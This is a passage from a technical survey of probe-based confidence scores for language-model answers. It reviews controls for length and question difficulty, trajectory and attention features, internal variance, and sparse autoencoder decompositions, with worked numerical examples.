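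This objection applies less to Aiersilan's other datasets. On TruthfulQA, the linear probes reached 0.904 to 0.915. They reached 0.998 to 1.0 on a set of simple statements whose right and wrong versions differ in one word, such as "Paris" and "Berlin", so length can explain little of that result. But the 400 statements in that set draw on only 78 facts, so many facts must appear several times. Unless the split kept statements of the same fact together, the probes were trained on some of the test facts. Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same dataset and names transfer as the next step.

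### Question difficulty

A probe can predict many errors by recognising hard questions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. We calculate from the solve rates that a rule using only the labels "easy" and "hard" would reach 0.77.

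The probe's AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. Difficulty therefore accounts for some of the overall AUROC but probably not all of it, although problems within each group still vary in difficulty. The probe may also have partly predicted which attempts would reach the token limit, since David stopped the model after 512 tokens and 566 of the 1,500 attempts ran that long.

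Comparing two answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. For each short logic puzzle, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, and Kirin sampled four answers.

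An earlier version of the experiment used the hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers already contained the right conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. The new version uses only the first 48 tokens and excludes answers that already contain a conclusion by that point.

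On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, but prompt length and the number of proof steps alone reached 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. On these, token probabilities combined with six facts about the puzzle reached 0.681, hidden states alone reached 0.683, and all of them together reached 0.734. The 95% interval for the improvement from adding hidden states ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so they may have added nothing.

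Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% (95% interval 64% to 83%). Token probabilities and puzzle features together scored it higher in 52%.

Kirin then found a possible explanation other than difficulty. In 78% of all 237 such pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It may therefore be detecting early signs that the model is about to rush to a conclusion. These signs are also present in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly from the same 48 tokens.

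Kirin ran the timing analysis after seeing the main result. The main result may be specific to this model and task. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57% on a related version of the model. Both intervals include 50%, which is chance.

### Signals that survive some controls

Some probes do transfer to other datasets, which is hard to explain if they rely only on quirks of their training data. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. As in the two-averages rule, the probe's direction was the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers. The paper computed this direction from trivia questions for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other datasets without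 retraining.

As a control, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the same questions, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, produced here by a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers could use a question's topic and wording but not the hidden states of the model under test. The better of them slightly outperformed the probe on trivia, but the probe did better on new datasets. The table shows the probe's lead, in hundredths of AUROC, over the best alternative, which may be one of these classifiers or the model's stated confidence.

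| New dataset | Probe's lead across the six models |
| --- | --- |
| Which country a city is in | 5 to 18 |
| Birth years of notable people | 10 to 22 |
| Olympic gold medals | 4 to 15 |
| Simple arithmetic | 28 to 39 |

No method predicted success well on GSM8K. More training data didn't help, although on the other datasets training on 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training on all 48,540. The problem seems to be multi-step reasoning, since the probe did transfer to sums such as 5 plus 2. David's results suggest that hidden states can predict success on mathematics if the probe is trained on mathematics and the model has started reasoning.

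This probe receives only the question, so it can't be using the length, style or authorship of an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence. But the probe may instead detect questions that are hard for most models, a concern Kadavath and colleagues raised about their own output head. Questions about small towns, for example, may be harder for most models than questions about capital cities. The embedding classifiers address this concern only to the extent that embeddings capture how obscure a town is. The probe also gives every answer to a question the same score, so it could not tell "Sydney" from "Canberra".

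Probes that take in the answer also show some evidence of transfer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on one multiple-choice benchmark at a time. Across eight reasoning benchmarks, including the one used for training, the probes picked the right answer 59.5% of the time on average, compared with about 29% for guessing. However, choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability per token reached 55.1% without any training.

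Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the text alone could account for their probes. They trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of 100 terms from the question and 100 from the answer, plus the length of each. Its AUROC was 0.564 for predicting whether Gemma 3 would endorse its first answer, 0.564 for whether it would change that answer, and 0.585 for whether its second answer was right. Their probe scored far higher, with 0.986 for endorsement and 0.921 for changes to wrong answers.

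This is good evidence against simple cues from words and length as the explanation, but it doesn't extend to every target. The first two targets describe what the model does, not whether it is right. On the third, the probe reached only 0.614 in trials where the first answer was wrong and the model changed it, close to the text-only figure. Kumaran and colleagues also did not run the control on whether the first answer was right, which is what a confidence score usually estimates.

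A text-only control can also miss information in the text if its classifier is too weak. On Kirin's first set of puzzles, a word-frequency classifier reached an AUROC of 0.641, well below the probe's 0.758. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for this task, reached 0.770 from the same text, but a second language model reached only 0.552. With only the word-frequency classifier or the second language model as a control, Kirin would have concluded that the hidden states held information missing from the text.

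### What controls leave open

Each of these controls removes some explanations for a probe's success and leaves others.

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain the success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test each task separately | Different error rates between tasks | Length, style or difficulty within a task |
| Compare answers of similar length | Length | Authorship, topic or difficulty |
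| Compare answers to the same question | Topic and difficulty | Wording, length or timing of the answer |
| Give the probe only the question | Every property of the answer | Difficulty or obscurity of the question |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | Cues that this classifier can find | Cues that a stronger classifier would find |
| Test on a different dataset | Cues found only in the training data | Cues that both datasets share |

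Even a probe that passed all six would not explain its scores. If "Sydney" got 0.42 from such a probe, we could set aside many explanations based on length or task type. The score might still be low because two cities were close candidates for the answer, because the model's training data contained little text about Australia, or because of some property nobody had thought to test.

The controls also measure a probe's behavior over many answers, while the user wants to know about one. A probe can keep a high AUROC within every length group and still give unusually low scores to one-word answers, if they are too rare to have much effect on the average. Length may therefore still affect the score for "Sydney", even if the controls rule it out for the dataset as a whole.

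## Confidence scores built from defined measurements

Giving a probe inputs that are defined before training can make its score easier to explain. An entry of the hidden state has no such definition, and its contribution to the score changes when researchers rotate the axes. Rotation doesn't change the length of a vector or the angle between two vectors, so researchers who use different axes can at least agree on what each term refers to in a score built from these measurements.

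### The path of MLP updates

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, build such a score for multiple-choice questions. In every layer ℓ, the MLP adds a vector m(ℓ) to the residual stream. The researchers record these vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks an option. The running sum

s(ℓ) = m(1) + m(2) + … + m(ℓ)

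traces a path that starts at zero and ends after the last layer. The attention modules also add to the residual stream, but the path leaves their contributions out. Eusebi and colleagues chose the MLPs because earlier work points to them as places where models store and recall facts.

They take eleven measurements of the path at each layer. The table explains three of them, with values for a toy model whose three layers add (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−3, 0). Its path runs through (3, 0) and (3, 4) and ends at (0, 4).

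| Measurement | Formula | Meaning | Value at layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature | 1 − cos(m(ℓ−1), m(ℓ)) | How sharply the path turns | 1 |
| Update-state alignment | cos(m(ℓ), s(ℓ−1)) | Whether the update adds to the sum so far or undoes part of it | −0.6 |
| Cumulative coherence | length of s(ℓ) / total length of the updates so far | How direct the path is, with 1 for a straight line | 4/10 = 0.4 |

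Some of the eleven measurements duplicate each other. Curvature is one minus the cosine between successive updates, which is also on the list, and two other measurements are numerically identical. The weight on one measurement in such a pair means little without the weight on the other, as with correlated entries of a hidden state.

### From measurements to a score

The score comes from a logistic regression that estimates the chance of an error, u, so the confidence score is 1 − u:

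u = σ(w·φ + v·(pφ) + b)

Here φ is the list of all measurements at all layers, p is the probability the model gives to its top answer, w and v are weights, and b is a constant. Each measurement enters once on its own and once multiplied by p. If curvature at layer 20 has the weights 0.1 and 0.5, the probe multiplies it by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30 when the top answer has probability 0.40, and by 0.55 when it has probability 0.90. This lets the same curvature count for more when the top answer has a higher probability.

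Eusebi and colleagues describe the input as eleven features, but the probe for Llama-3.1-8B has more than 600 possible terms because the model has 32 layers and each measurement has two terms. To reduce the number of terms, they use an elastic-net penalty, which combines the squares of the weights with their absolute values. The absolute-value part pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those terms from the probe.

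Despite the paper's title, the score is not calibrated as it stands. Training gives the wrong answers, taken together, the same weight as the right answers. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, an estimate of u = 0.5 therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 20%, not 50%. This weighting doesn't affect the evaluation, which measures ranking.

### Results when the model may abstain

The researchers test the score by letting the model decline the questions on which its confidence is lowest. They calculate the error rate for the most confident answer, then for the top two, and so on up to all answers. The average of these rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, and lower is better. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is 0.197. Swapping the third and fourth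 answers would lower it to 0.13. AURC also depends on how many answers are wrong, so researchers can use it only to compare confidence scores for the same model on the same questions.

The tests cover nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, a wider range than in most work on probes, and five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions each. The trajectory score had a lower AURC than the top answer's probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was large where that probability ranked answers badly and often negligible elsewhere. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100. In HaluSum, one of the five datasets, the model chooses a summary of a document.

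| Model and dataset | Top answer's probability | Trajectory score | Raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluSum | 25.6 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

The last column comes from a neural network trained on the hidden states of every layer. Eusebi and colleagues write that their trajectory score matches or beats it in 24 combinations, but they count a deficit of up to one point as a match. In their full results, the trajectory score is equal or better in 10 of the 45 combinations. It does worse than raw activations for every model on HaluSum and on HaluDial, a dialogue dataset. The neural network's greater flexibility may explain part of that gap, since the trajectory score is linear in its inputs apart from the factor p.

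The researchers fit a separate probe for each model and dataset. When they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the score beat the top answer's probability in only some combinations.

### Lookback ratio and internal variance

Other researchers start from where the model attends. An attention module has several heads, and for each new token every head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, define the lookback ratio of a head as

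LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

where A(context) is the average weight on a token of the prompt and A(new) is the average weight on a token the model has already written. If ten prompt tokens share a weight of 0.6 and four written tokens share 0.4, the averages are 0.06 and 0.10 and the ratio is 0.375. The idea, as *LEMON* (2026) restates it, is that a token written while the model attends mainly to its own earlier words is more likely to be a hallucination.

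To detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support, Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, so the classifier used 1,024 numbers. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it reached an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.836 for the best hidden-state classifier. When trained on summaries and tested on question answering, it scored lower than the hidden-state classifier, at 0.820 compared with 0.847. Its lead was clearer when the classifiers had to judge every window of eight tokens instead of passages already marked out, but its AUROC was then only 0.66.

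Internal variance measures how much a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hidden states are spread differently across layers when a model is uncertain, and combines three numbers. The first, circular variance, measures spread in direction. It is 1 minus the length of the average hidden state, after each layer's state is rescaled to length 1. It is zero if all the hidden states point the same way, and about 0.29 for two at right angles. The second, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, measures overall spread, including differences in size. The third is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, an ordinary measure of output uncertainty.

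*D-Score* (2026), one recent addition to this family of scores, measures how many directions a text's hidden states occupy at one layer, on the theory that false claims spread them over more directions.

### The factorised study

Papers that propose a new measurement often also change the training data, the classifier and the grading, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind internal variance, varies these choices separately. It compares 19 representations on seven datasets and five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Eight representations summarise hidden states, five use output probabilities, two use attention, and four combine types. The datasets contain short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

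The table gives AUROC for linear probes. The first column of results averages all five models, while the other two are for Qwen3-8B only.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same question format | New question format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
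| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Log-determinant alone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Circular variance alone | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On the dataset used for training, other inputs rarely outperformed raw hidden states and attention features. More flexible classifiers helped weak inputs but added little to strong ones, and they generally made transfer worse. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful performance. On SciQ, a set of science questions, labels from a language model agreed with a human's 94% of the time, compared with 55% for labels from ROUGE-L, and probes trained on the language model's labels did better.

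When the question format changed, internal variance was well ahead. It also had the lowest calibration error on familiar data, 0.15 compared with 0.22 for the last hidden state. Srey and colleagues conclude that several structured features, which summarise output probabilities or the spread across layers, hold up better under transfer than raw hidden states and attention features. The lookback ratio, an attention feature, fell almost to chance. However, one structured feature, circular variance alone, scored below both kinds of hidden state. The ranking of the features also changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B. An independent replication would be valuable because the best feature is the researchers' own. In their earlier paper, which tested another model on a different mix of datasets, the AUROC of internal variance fell 12 points under transfer, to only 0.61, while that of hidden states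 fell 22 points.

In the two rows for single measurements, the probes oddly did better on new datasets than on their own. A probe with one input can learn little more than whether a high value is a good or a bad sign. Srey and colleagues found that what these probes learned was unstable, and that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test questions in nearly opposite orders.

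They then tested the probes on open-ended text, having trained them only on the seven question datasets. Three models wrote short passages about 500 people, places, works and events, and a language model split the passages into single factual claims. The table shows average AUROC over eight subject areas.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
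| Lookback ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

These results are modest. Internal variance did no better than token entropy, which is one of its three components and needs no labels. The grades are also less certain here, because another language model judged the claims in these eight areas without reference documents.

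### What the measurements explain

Suppose a trajectory score gives "Sydney" a confidence of 0.42, so that the total inside σ is 0.32. The model gave Sydney a probability of 0.40, and the path's curvature at layer 20 is 1.2. With the weights from the earlier example, the curvature contributes 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36 to the total. Without it, the total would be −0.04 and the confidence 0.51. The explanation "The score is low because the path curved at layer 20" is therefore faithful to the score, and anyone with the weights can confirm it.

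The user still can't tell from a bend in the path what the model lacked, because a close rival answer, a gap in its knowledge or a shortcut could each cause one. A bend also isn't a consistent sign of error. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, Eusebi and colleagues find that smoother updates in the last quarter of the network raise the estimated risk.

The paper also explains its results in plainer words, but these explanations claim more than it measured. It attributes errors on HaluSum to "premature commitment" followed by a late correction. Yet alignment with the path's endpoint, measured just past the middle of the network, has a negative weight, so a path that aligns by then gets a lower risk of error. The interaction with p could change this for confident answers. The word "commitment" also implies a decision, though the paper only measures an angle between two vectors. And because it analyses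 only recorded MLP updates, it can't show that early alignment causes errors.

The lookback ratio seems closer to a reason, since a user can act on "the model paid little attention to the document." But Chuang and colleagues found that a high ratio counts in favor of an answer for some heads and against it for others, and that the classifier needs both groups. They suggest, but did not test, that the second group keeps the text consistent with itself. The question about the capital of Australia comes with no document, so a low ratio can't mean that the model failed to use one.

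Another experiment by Srey and colleagues casts doubt on whether internal variance describes the model that made the error. They passed Qwen3-8B's claims through the smaller Qwen3-4B and measured internal variance in the smaller model. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.68 using Qwen3-8B's own hidden states. For claims by Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.63 compared with 0.59. Measurements from a model that didn't write the claims can't describe how they were produced, so they must work for some other reason, such as reflecting how plausible or obscure a claim is. The same may be true of measurements from the model that wrote them.

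How well a measurement transfers does not determine how well it explains a confidence score. Internal variance kept most of its accuracy across question formats, but a user learns from it only how spread out the hidden states were. The lookback ratio is easier to describe but did much worse in the same test. None of these measurements refers to the content of an answer, so no weighting of them could produce a statement about Sydney and Canberra. Such a statement would need inputs tied to particular subjects or concepts, which researchers try to obtain by learning a dictionary of directions from the hidden states.

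## How sparse autoencoder features break a score into parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If one of these directions appears mainly in text about Australian cities, a user could understand what it contributes to a probe's score, but not what a raw hidden-state entry such as number 2,071 contributes.

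### Why single entries mix concepts

Most neurons, which are the entries of the vector inside an MLP, don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, but the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

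Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. They call this superposition. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two.

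Suppose the network stores all five features, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle. If only the first is active, with strength 1, measuring the vector along each direction gives 1 for the first, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. The network can remove the false readings by subtracting a threshold and setting anything negative to zero. But if the first and third features are both active with strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the second direction. The vector is then the same as if the second feature alone were active at 0.62, so no method can distinguish the two cases using only the vector. Superposition works only because features are rarely active together, so the explanation with the fewest features is usually right.

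The residual stream can also hold features in superposition, so a hidden state with 4,096 entries may represent far more than 4,096 features. If it does, no rotation of its axes could give every feature its own axis.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons don't mix concepts, and concluded that this doesn't work for language models. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can give the correct token all the probability in that case but must split it evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × log 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes two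 concepts. Bricken and colleagues then looked for directions that represent individual concepts in models that were already trained.

### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE has two steps. In the notation used for probes above,

z = S(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b_pre from the hidden state h, then uses the weights W_enc and the constants b_enc to compute one number for each of m features. The sparsity rule S sets most of these numbers to zero, and those that remain are the features' activations. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's direction d by its activation, sums the results and adds b_pre back to produce the reconstruction, ĥ.

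The dictionary is much larger than the hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, Patel and colleagues used published SAEs with 32,768 features per layer.

Bricken and colleagues used a rule called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and encouraged sparsity through the training loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activations, so the SAE uses a feature only if it reduces the first part by more than it adds to the second. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 has a true strength of a and an activation of z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 4 and λ = 0.5, the activation is 3.75.

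Other rules avoid this. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE needs a lot of data but no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP of a one-layer model, periodically resetting features that had stopped activating. Their loss does not measure how a feature affects the model's output, which they see as an advantage because they can use those effects as an independent check on what the SAE has found. The loss also does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so training does not specifically favor preserving the information a probe uses.

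### How features get their labels

Researchers label SAE features after training. They run the language model and the SAE over a large collection of text, record each feature's activation at every token, and collect the passages where that activation is strongest. A person or another language model then reads these passages and briefly describes what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues also list the tokens that each feature makes more or less likely, as a second kind of evidence for what the feature represents.

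Researchers can test a label by giving a language model only the label and asking it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the label.

Such a test matters because several labels often fit the same passages. Suppose a feature's strongest passages mention Sydney, Auckland and Toronto. Both "large cities in the Commonwealth" and "largest cities that are not capitals" fit all three. Passages about London and Istanbul would distinguish the two labels, but the collection may not include them, or they may not be among the few passages the labeller reads. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask that a description hold across a diverse set of texts, including ones written to test it, and that it match the feature's effects on later layers.

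### Training a classifier on the features

One way to use features in a confidence score is to train a new detector on them. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemma-2-9B and published SAEs that have 131,072 features per layer, about 30 of which are active at a time.

Chen and colleagues first choose the layers. At each layer, they average the feature activations of all factual samples and measure every sample's squared distance from this average. The distance is larger for hallucinations than for factual samples, and the gap grows from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35. They call the distance "potential energy" and its growth a phase transition. These physical terms overstate what was measured. The distance isn't corrected for overall activation size, so the gap would also grow if activations simply became larger in later layers.

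These 13 layers have about 1.7 million features between them. To choose 100, the researchers estimate how much each one favors the wrong answer over the right one:

C = z × d·(u_wrong − u_correct)

Here u_wrong and u_correct are the vectors the model uses, after its last layer, to compute the scores of the two answer tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.06 to the score for "Sydney" and subtracts 0.02 from the score for "Canberra". Then C is 5 × 0.08, or 0.4. Chen and colleagues keep the features with the largest average magnitude of C in the training data. Computing C requires knowing the right answer, so it can help select features but can't score new answers.

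The paper describes the selected features as mechanistically responsible for hallucinations. This claim is stronger than C supports, because C covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. The 18 layers after layer 23 also read the residual stream and can strengthen, cancel or reverse a feature's effect. The paper doesn't test the claim by altering features while the model runs.

The detector is a logistic regression on the 100 activations, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that sets some of them to zero. It reaches an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval. Each feature contributes its weight times its activation, and because the detector has no other inputs, these contributions and a constant account for the whole score.

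The size of a feature's contribution depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues rescale every activation to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For example, a feature might have a weight of 0.5, an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. An activation of 8 becomes (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5 and contributes 0.75. An activation of zero becomes −0.5 and contributes −0.25, so the list of reasons includes a feature that is absent from the answer. Researchers could instead move the averages into the constant, which would fall by 0.25 for this feature. The feature would then contribute 1.0 at an activation of 8 and nothing at zero, and every score would stay the same. Chen and colleagues' method compares the answer with an average one, while the alternative compares it with one in which the feature is absent, so researchers need to state which baseline an explanation uses.

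The penalty can also make the choice of features arbitrary. The residual stream carries information forward, so the SAEs at neighboring layers may contain near-copies of the same feature. As with correlated entries of a hidden state, weight can move from one copy to the other without changing the scores. A penalty on squared weights would divide the weight evenly between the copies, but a penalty on absolute values doesn't favor any division. An explanation may therefore include the copy from layer 27 or the one from layer 28 for reasons unrelated to the answer.

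Chen and colleagues name four of the features, based on the samples that activate them most:

| Feature | Pattern in the strongest samples | Hallucinations among the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 27, no. 9659 | A year replaced by 1993 | 10 |
| Layer 28, no. 87984 | Numbers shifted, for example by four years | 10 |
| Layer 23, no. 71479 | Confusion within a field, such as Tesla and Edison | 9 |
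| Layer 24, no. 35793 | One celebrity replaced by another, such as Jobs and Gates | 10 |

These labels come closer to giving a reason than the earlier scores do. A user who reads "The model may have confused two people in the same field" knows what to check. But the researchers looked for features whose most strongly activating samples were all hallucinations, so the labels were bound to describe kinds of error. A feature that activates on any mention of a famous inventor could look like a confusion feature if most of the sample's sentences about inventors happened to be wrong.

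### Setting the weights by counting

*SUE* (Ficsor and Berend, 2025) also uses a dictionary, but it calculates the dictionary's weights from counts instead of training a classifier. Ficsor and Berend fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to sort texts into categories such as toxic or neutral. These models don't write answers, so the method hasn't yet been tested on the kind of error in the Sydney example.

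Each text has one summary vector. Ficsor and Berend learn a dictionary of 256 to 768 directions, which they call atoms, using only texts that the model classified correctly. For each new text, an optimisation procedure, rather than an encoder, searches for the sparse combination of atoms that best reproduces the vector.

They then measure how often each atom is active when the model is right, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

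PMI(atom, correct) = log [P(atom and correct) / (P(atom) × P(correct))]

Suppose the model classified 800 of 1,000 texts correctly. An atom active in 100 texts, 40 of them classified correctly, has a PMI of log(0.04 / (0.1 × 0.8)) = −0.69. An atom active in 200 texts, 190 of them classified correctly, has a PMI of log(0.19 / (0.2 × 0.8)) = 0.17. A text's uncertainty score is the negative sum of each atom's coefficient times its PMI. If a text uses the first atom with a coefficient of 0.5 and the second with 0.3, its score is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. A higher score means more uncertainty, but the score isn't a probability.

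This weight has a meaning on its own, whereas a weight in a logistic regression depends on which other features the researchers included. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy when the atom is active to its overall accuracy, so −0.69 means that the model was right half as often as usual. But PMI ignores overlap, so two atoms that always occur together each count in full, as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

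For accurate models, PMI also lets one atom lower confidence a great deal but raise it only slightly. An atom's PMI has no lower limit, but it can't exceed the logarithm of 1 divided by the model's overall accuracy. BERT reached 97% accuracy on ParaDetox, a set of toxic and neutral texts, so the upper limit there is 0.03.

Ficsor and Berend plot each atom's contribution for nine ParaDetox texts that the model misclassified despite high confidence. Six contained no atom that pointed toward uncertainty, and the other three contained one or two. The plot shows exactly how each score came about, but the atoms have no labels. The researchers explain particular mistakes by reading the texts. In one case they found a nearly identical sentence with the opposite label, so the dataset seems to be at fault.

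### Decomposing an existing probe

Both methods build a new detector. If a developer already has a linear probe and wants to explain its scores, there is another option, which follows from the definitions above. Let e be the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reproduce:

h = ĥ + e = b_pre + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + e

Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights w and adding its constant b gives

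w·h + b = (b + w·b_pre) + z₁(w·d₁) + … + zₘ(w·dₘ) + w·e

The left side is the total that the probe converts into its score. The first term on the right is the same for every answer. Each feature adds its activation times w·d, the change in the total per unit of activation. The last term, w·e, is the contribution from the part of the hidden state that the features don't explain.

Suppose a probe predicts whether "Sydney" is wrong, so a high score means a likely error. The labels and numbers in the table are invented.

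| Part | Activation | w·d | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Largest cities that are not capitals" | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| "Encyclopedia-style statements" | 2.0 | −0.30 | −0.6 |
| "Australia and New Zealand" | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

The sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77, so the probe gives a 77% chance that the answer is wrong. Without the error term, the total is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. A tool that listed only the constant and the three features would therefore explain a score of 69%, not the 77% that the user sees.

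The contributions add up before the sigmoid is applied. Removing the first feature lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.2 and the estimate from 0.77 to 0.55, a drop of 22 points. If the total had been 3.2, removing the same contribution would have lowered the estimate by only six points, from 0.96 to 0.90. A tool can therefore show how much a feature contributes to the total, but it can't give the feature's effect on the estimate as a fixed number of percentage points.

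The decomposition removes the dependence on axes described earlier, because rotating the hidden states also rotates the probe's weights and the SAE's directions, leaving every w·d the same. It also works for probes that first rescale each entry, because that rescaling can be included in w and b. The SAE must come from the same layer as the probe. The probe must also be linear, because the score of a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's has no single exact split.

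Researchers can also use a feature's contribution to predict what will happen if they suppress the feature. Patel and colleagues suppress features by computing the reconstruction with and without them and adding the difference to the original hidden state. For one feature, this subtracts zd and leaves the error term e in place. In the example, suppressing the first feature lowers the probe's total by exactly 1.0. If researchers instead replaced the hidden state with the altered reconstruction, they would also remove the error term. The estimate would then fall to 0.45 instead of 0.55, and they would wrongly attribute the extra drop to the feature.

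### Why the error term can be large

An SAE can reconstruct hidden states well and still lose the information a probe uses. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduces the first perfectly and always replaces the second with its average misses only about 1% of the variance. But if the probe puts all its weight on the second entry, the differences between its scores come entirely from the reconstruction error term, w·e, and not from the features.

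Real SAEs could fail in the same way. The squared-error loss rewards them for reproducing directions along which hidden states vary a lot. Cho and colleagues found that probes need only two to eight directions to detect correctness, but hidden states may not vary much along those directions.

The error term w·e can be large even when the average reconstruction error is small. Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.01. If this is an average over the 3,584 entries of Gemma-2-9B's hidden state, an error vector at that limit has a length of about 6. For a linear probe whose weight vector has a length of 0.2, w·e could then lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2, and at one extreme it would be as large as the total in the example.

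The usual value of w·e depends on the direction of the errors. If their directions were random, w·e would typically be about 0.02, because in so many dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to w. Large values arise when the SAE repeatedly misses the same thing. It may have no feature for what the probe detects, or its penalty may make its activation too low for a feature that the probe uses. In the second case, part of the feature's contribution ends up in the error term. With the earlier figures, an activation of 3.75 for a feature of strength 4 adds 0.25 × (w·d) to w·e.

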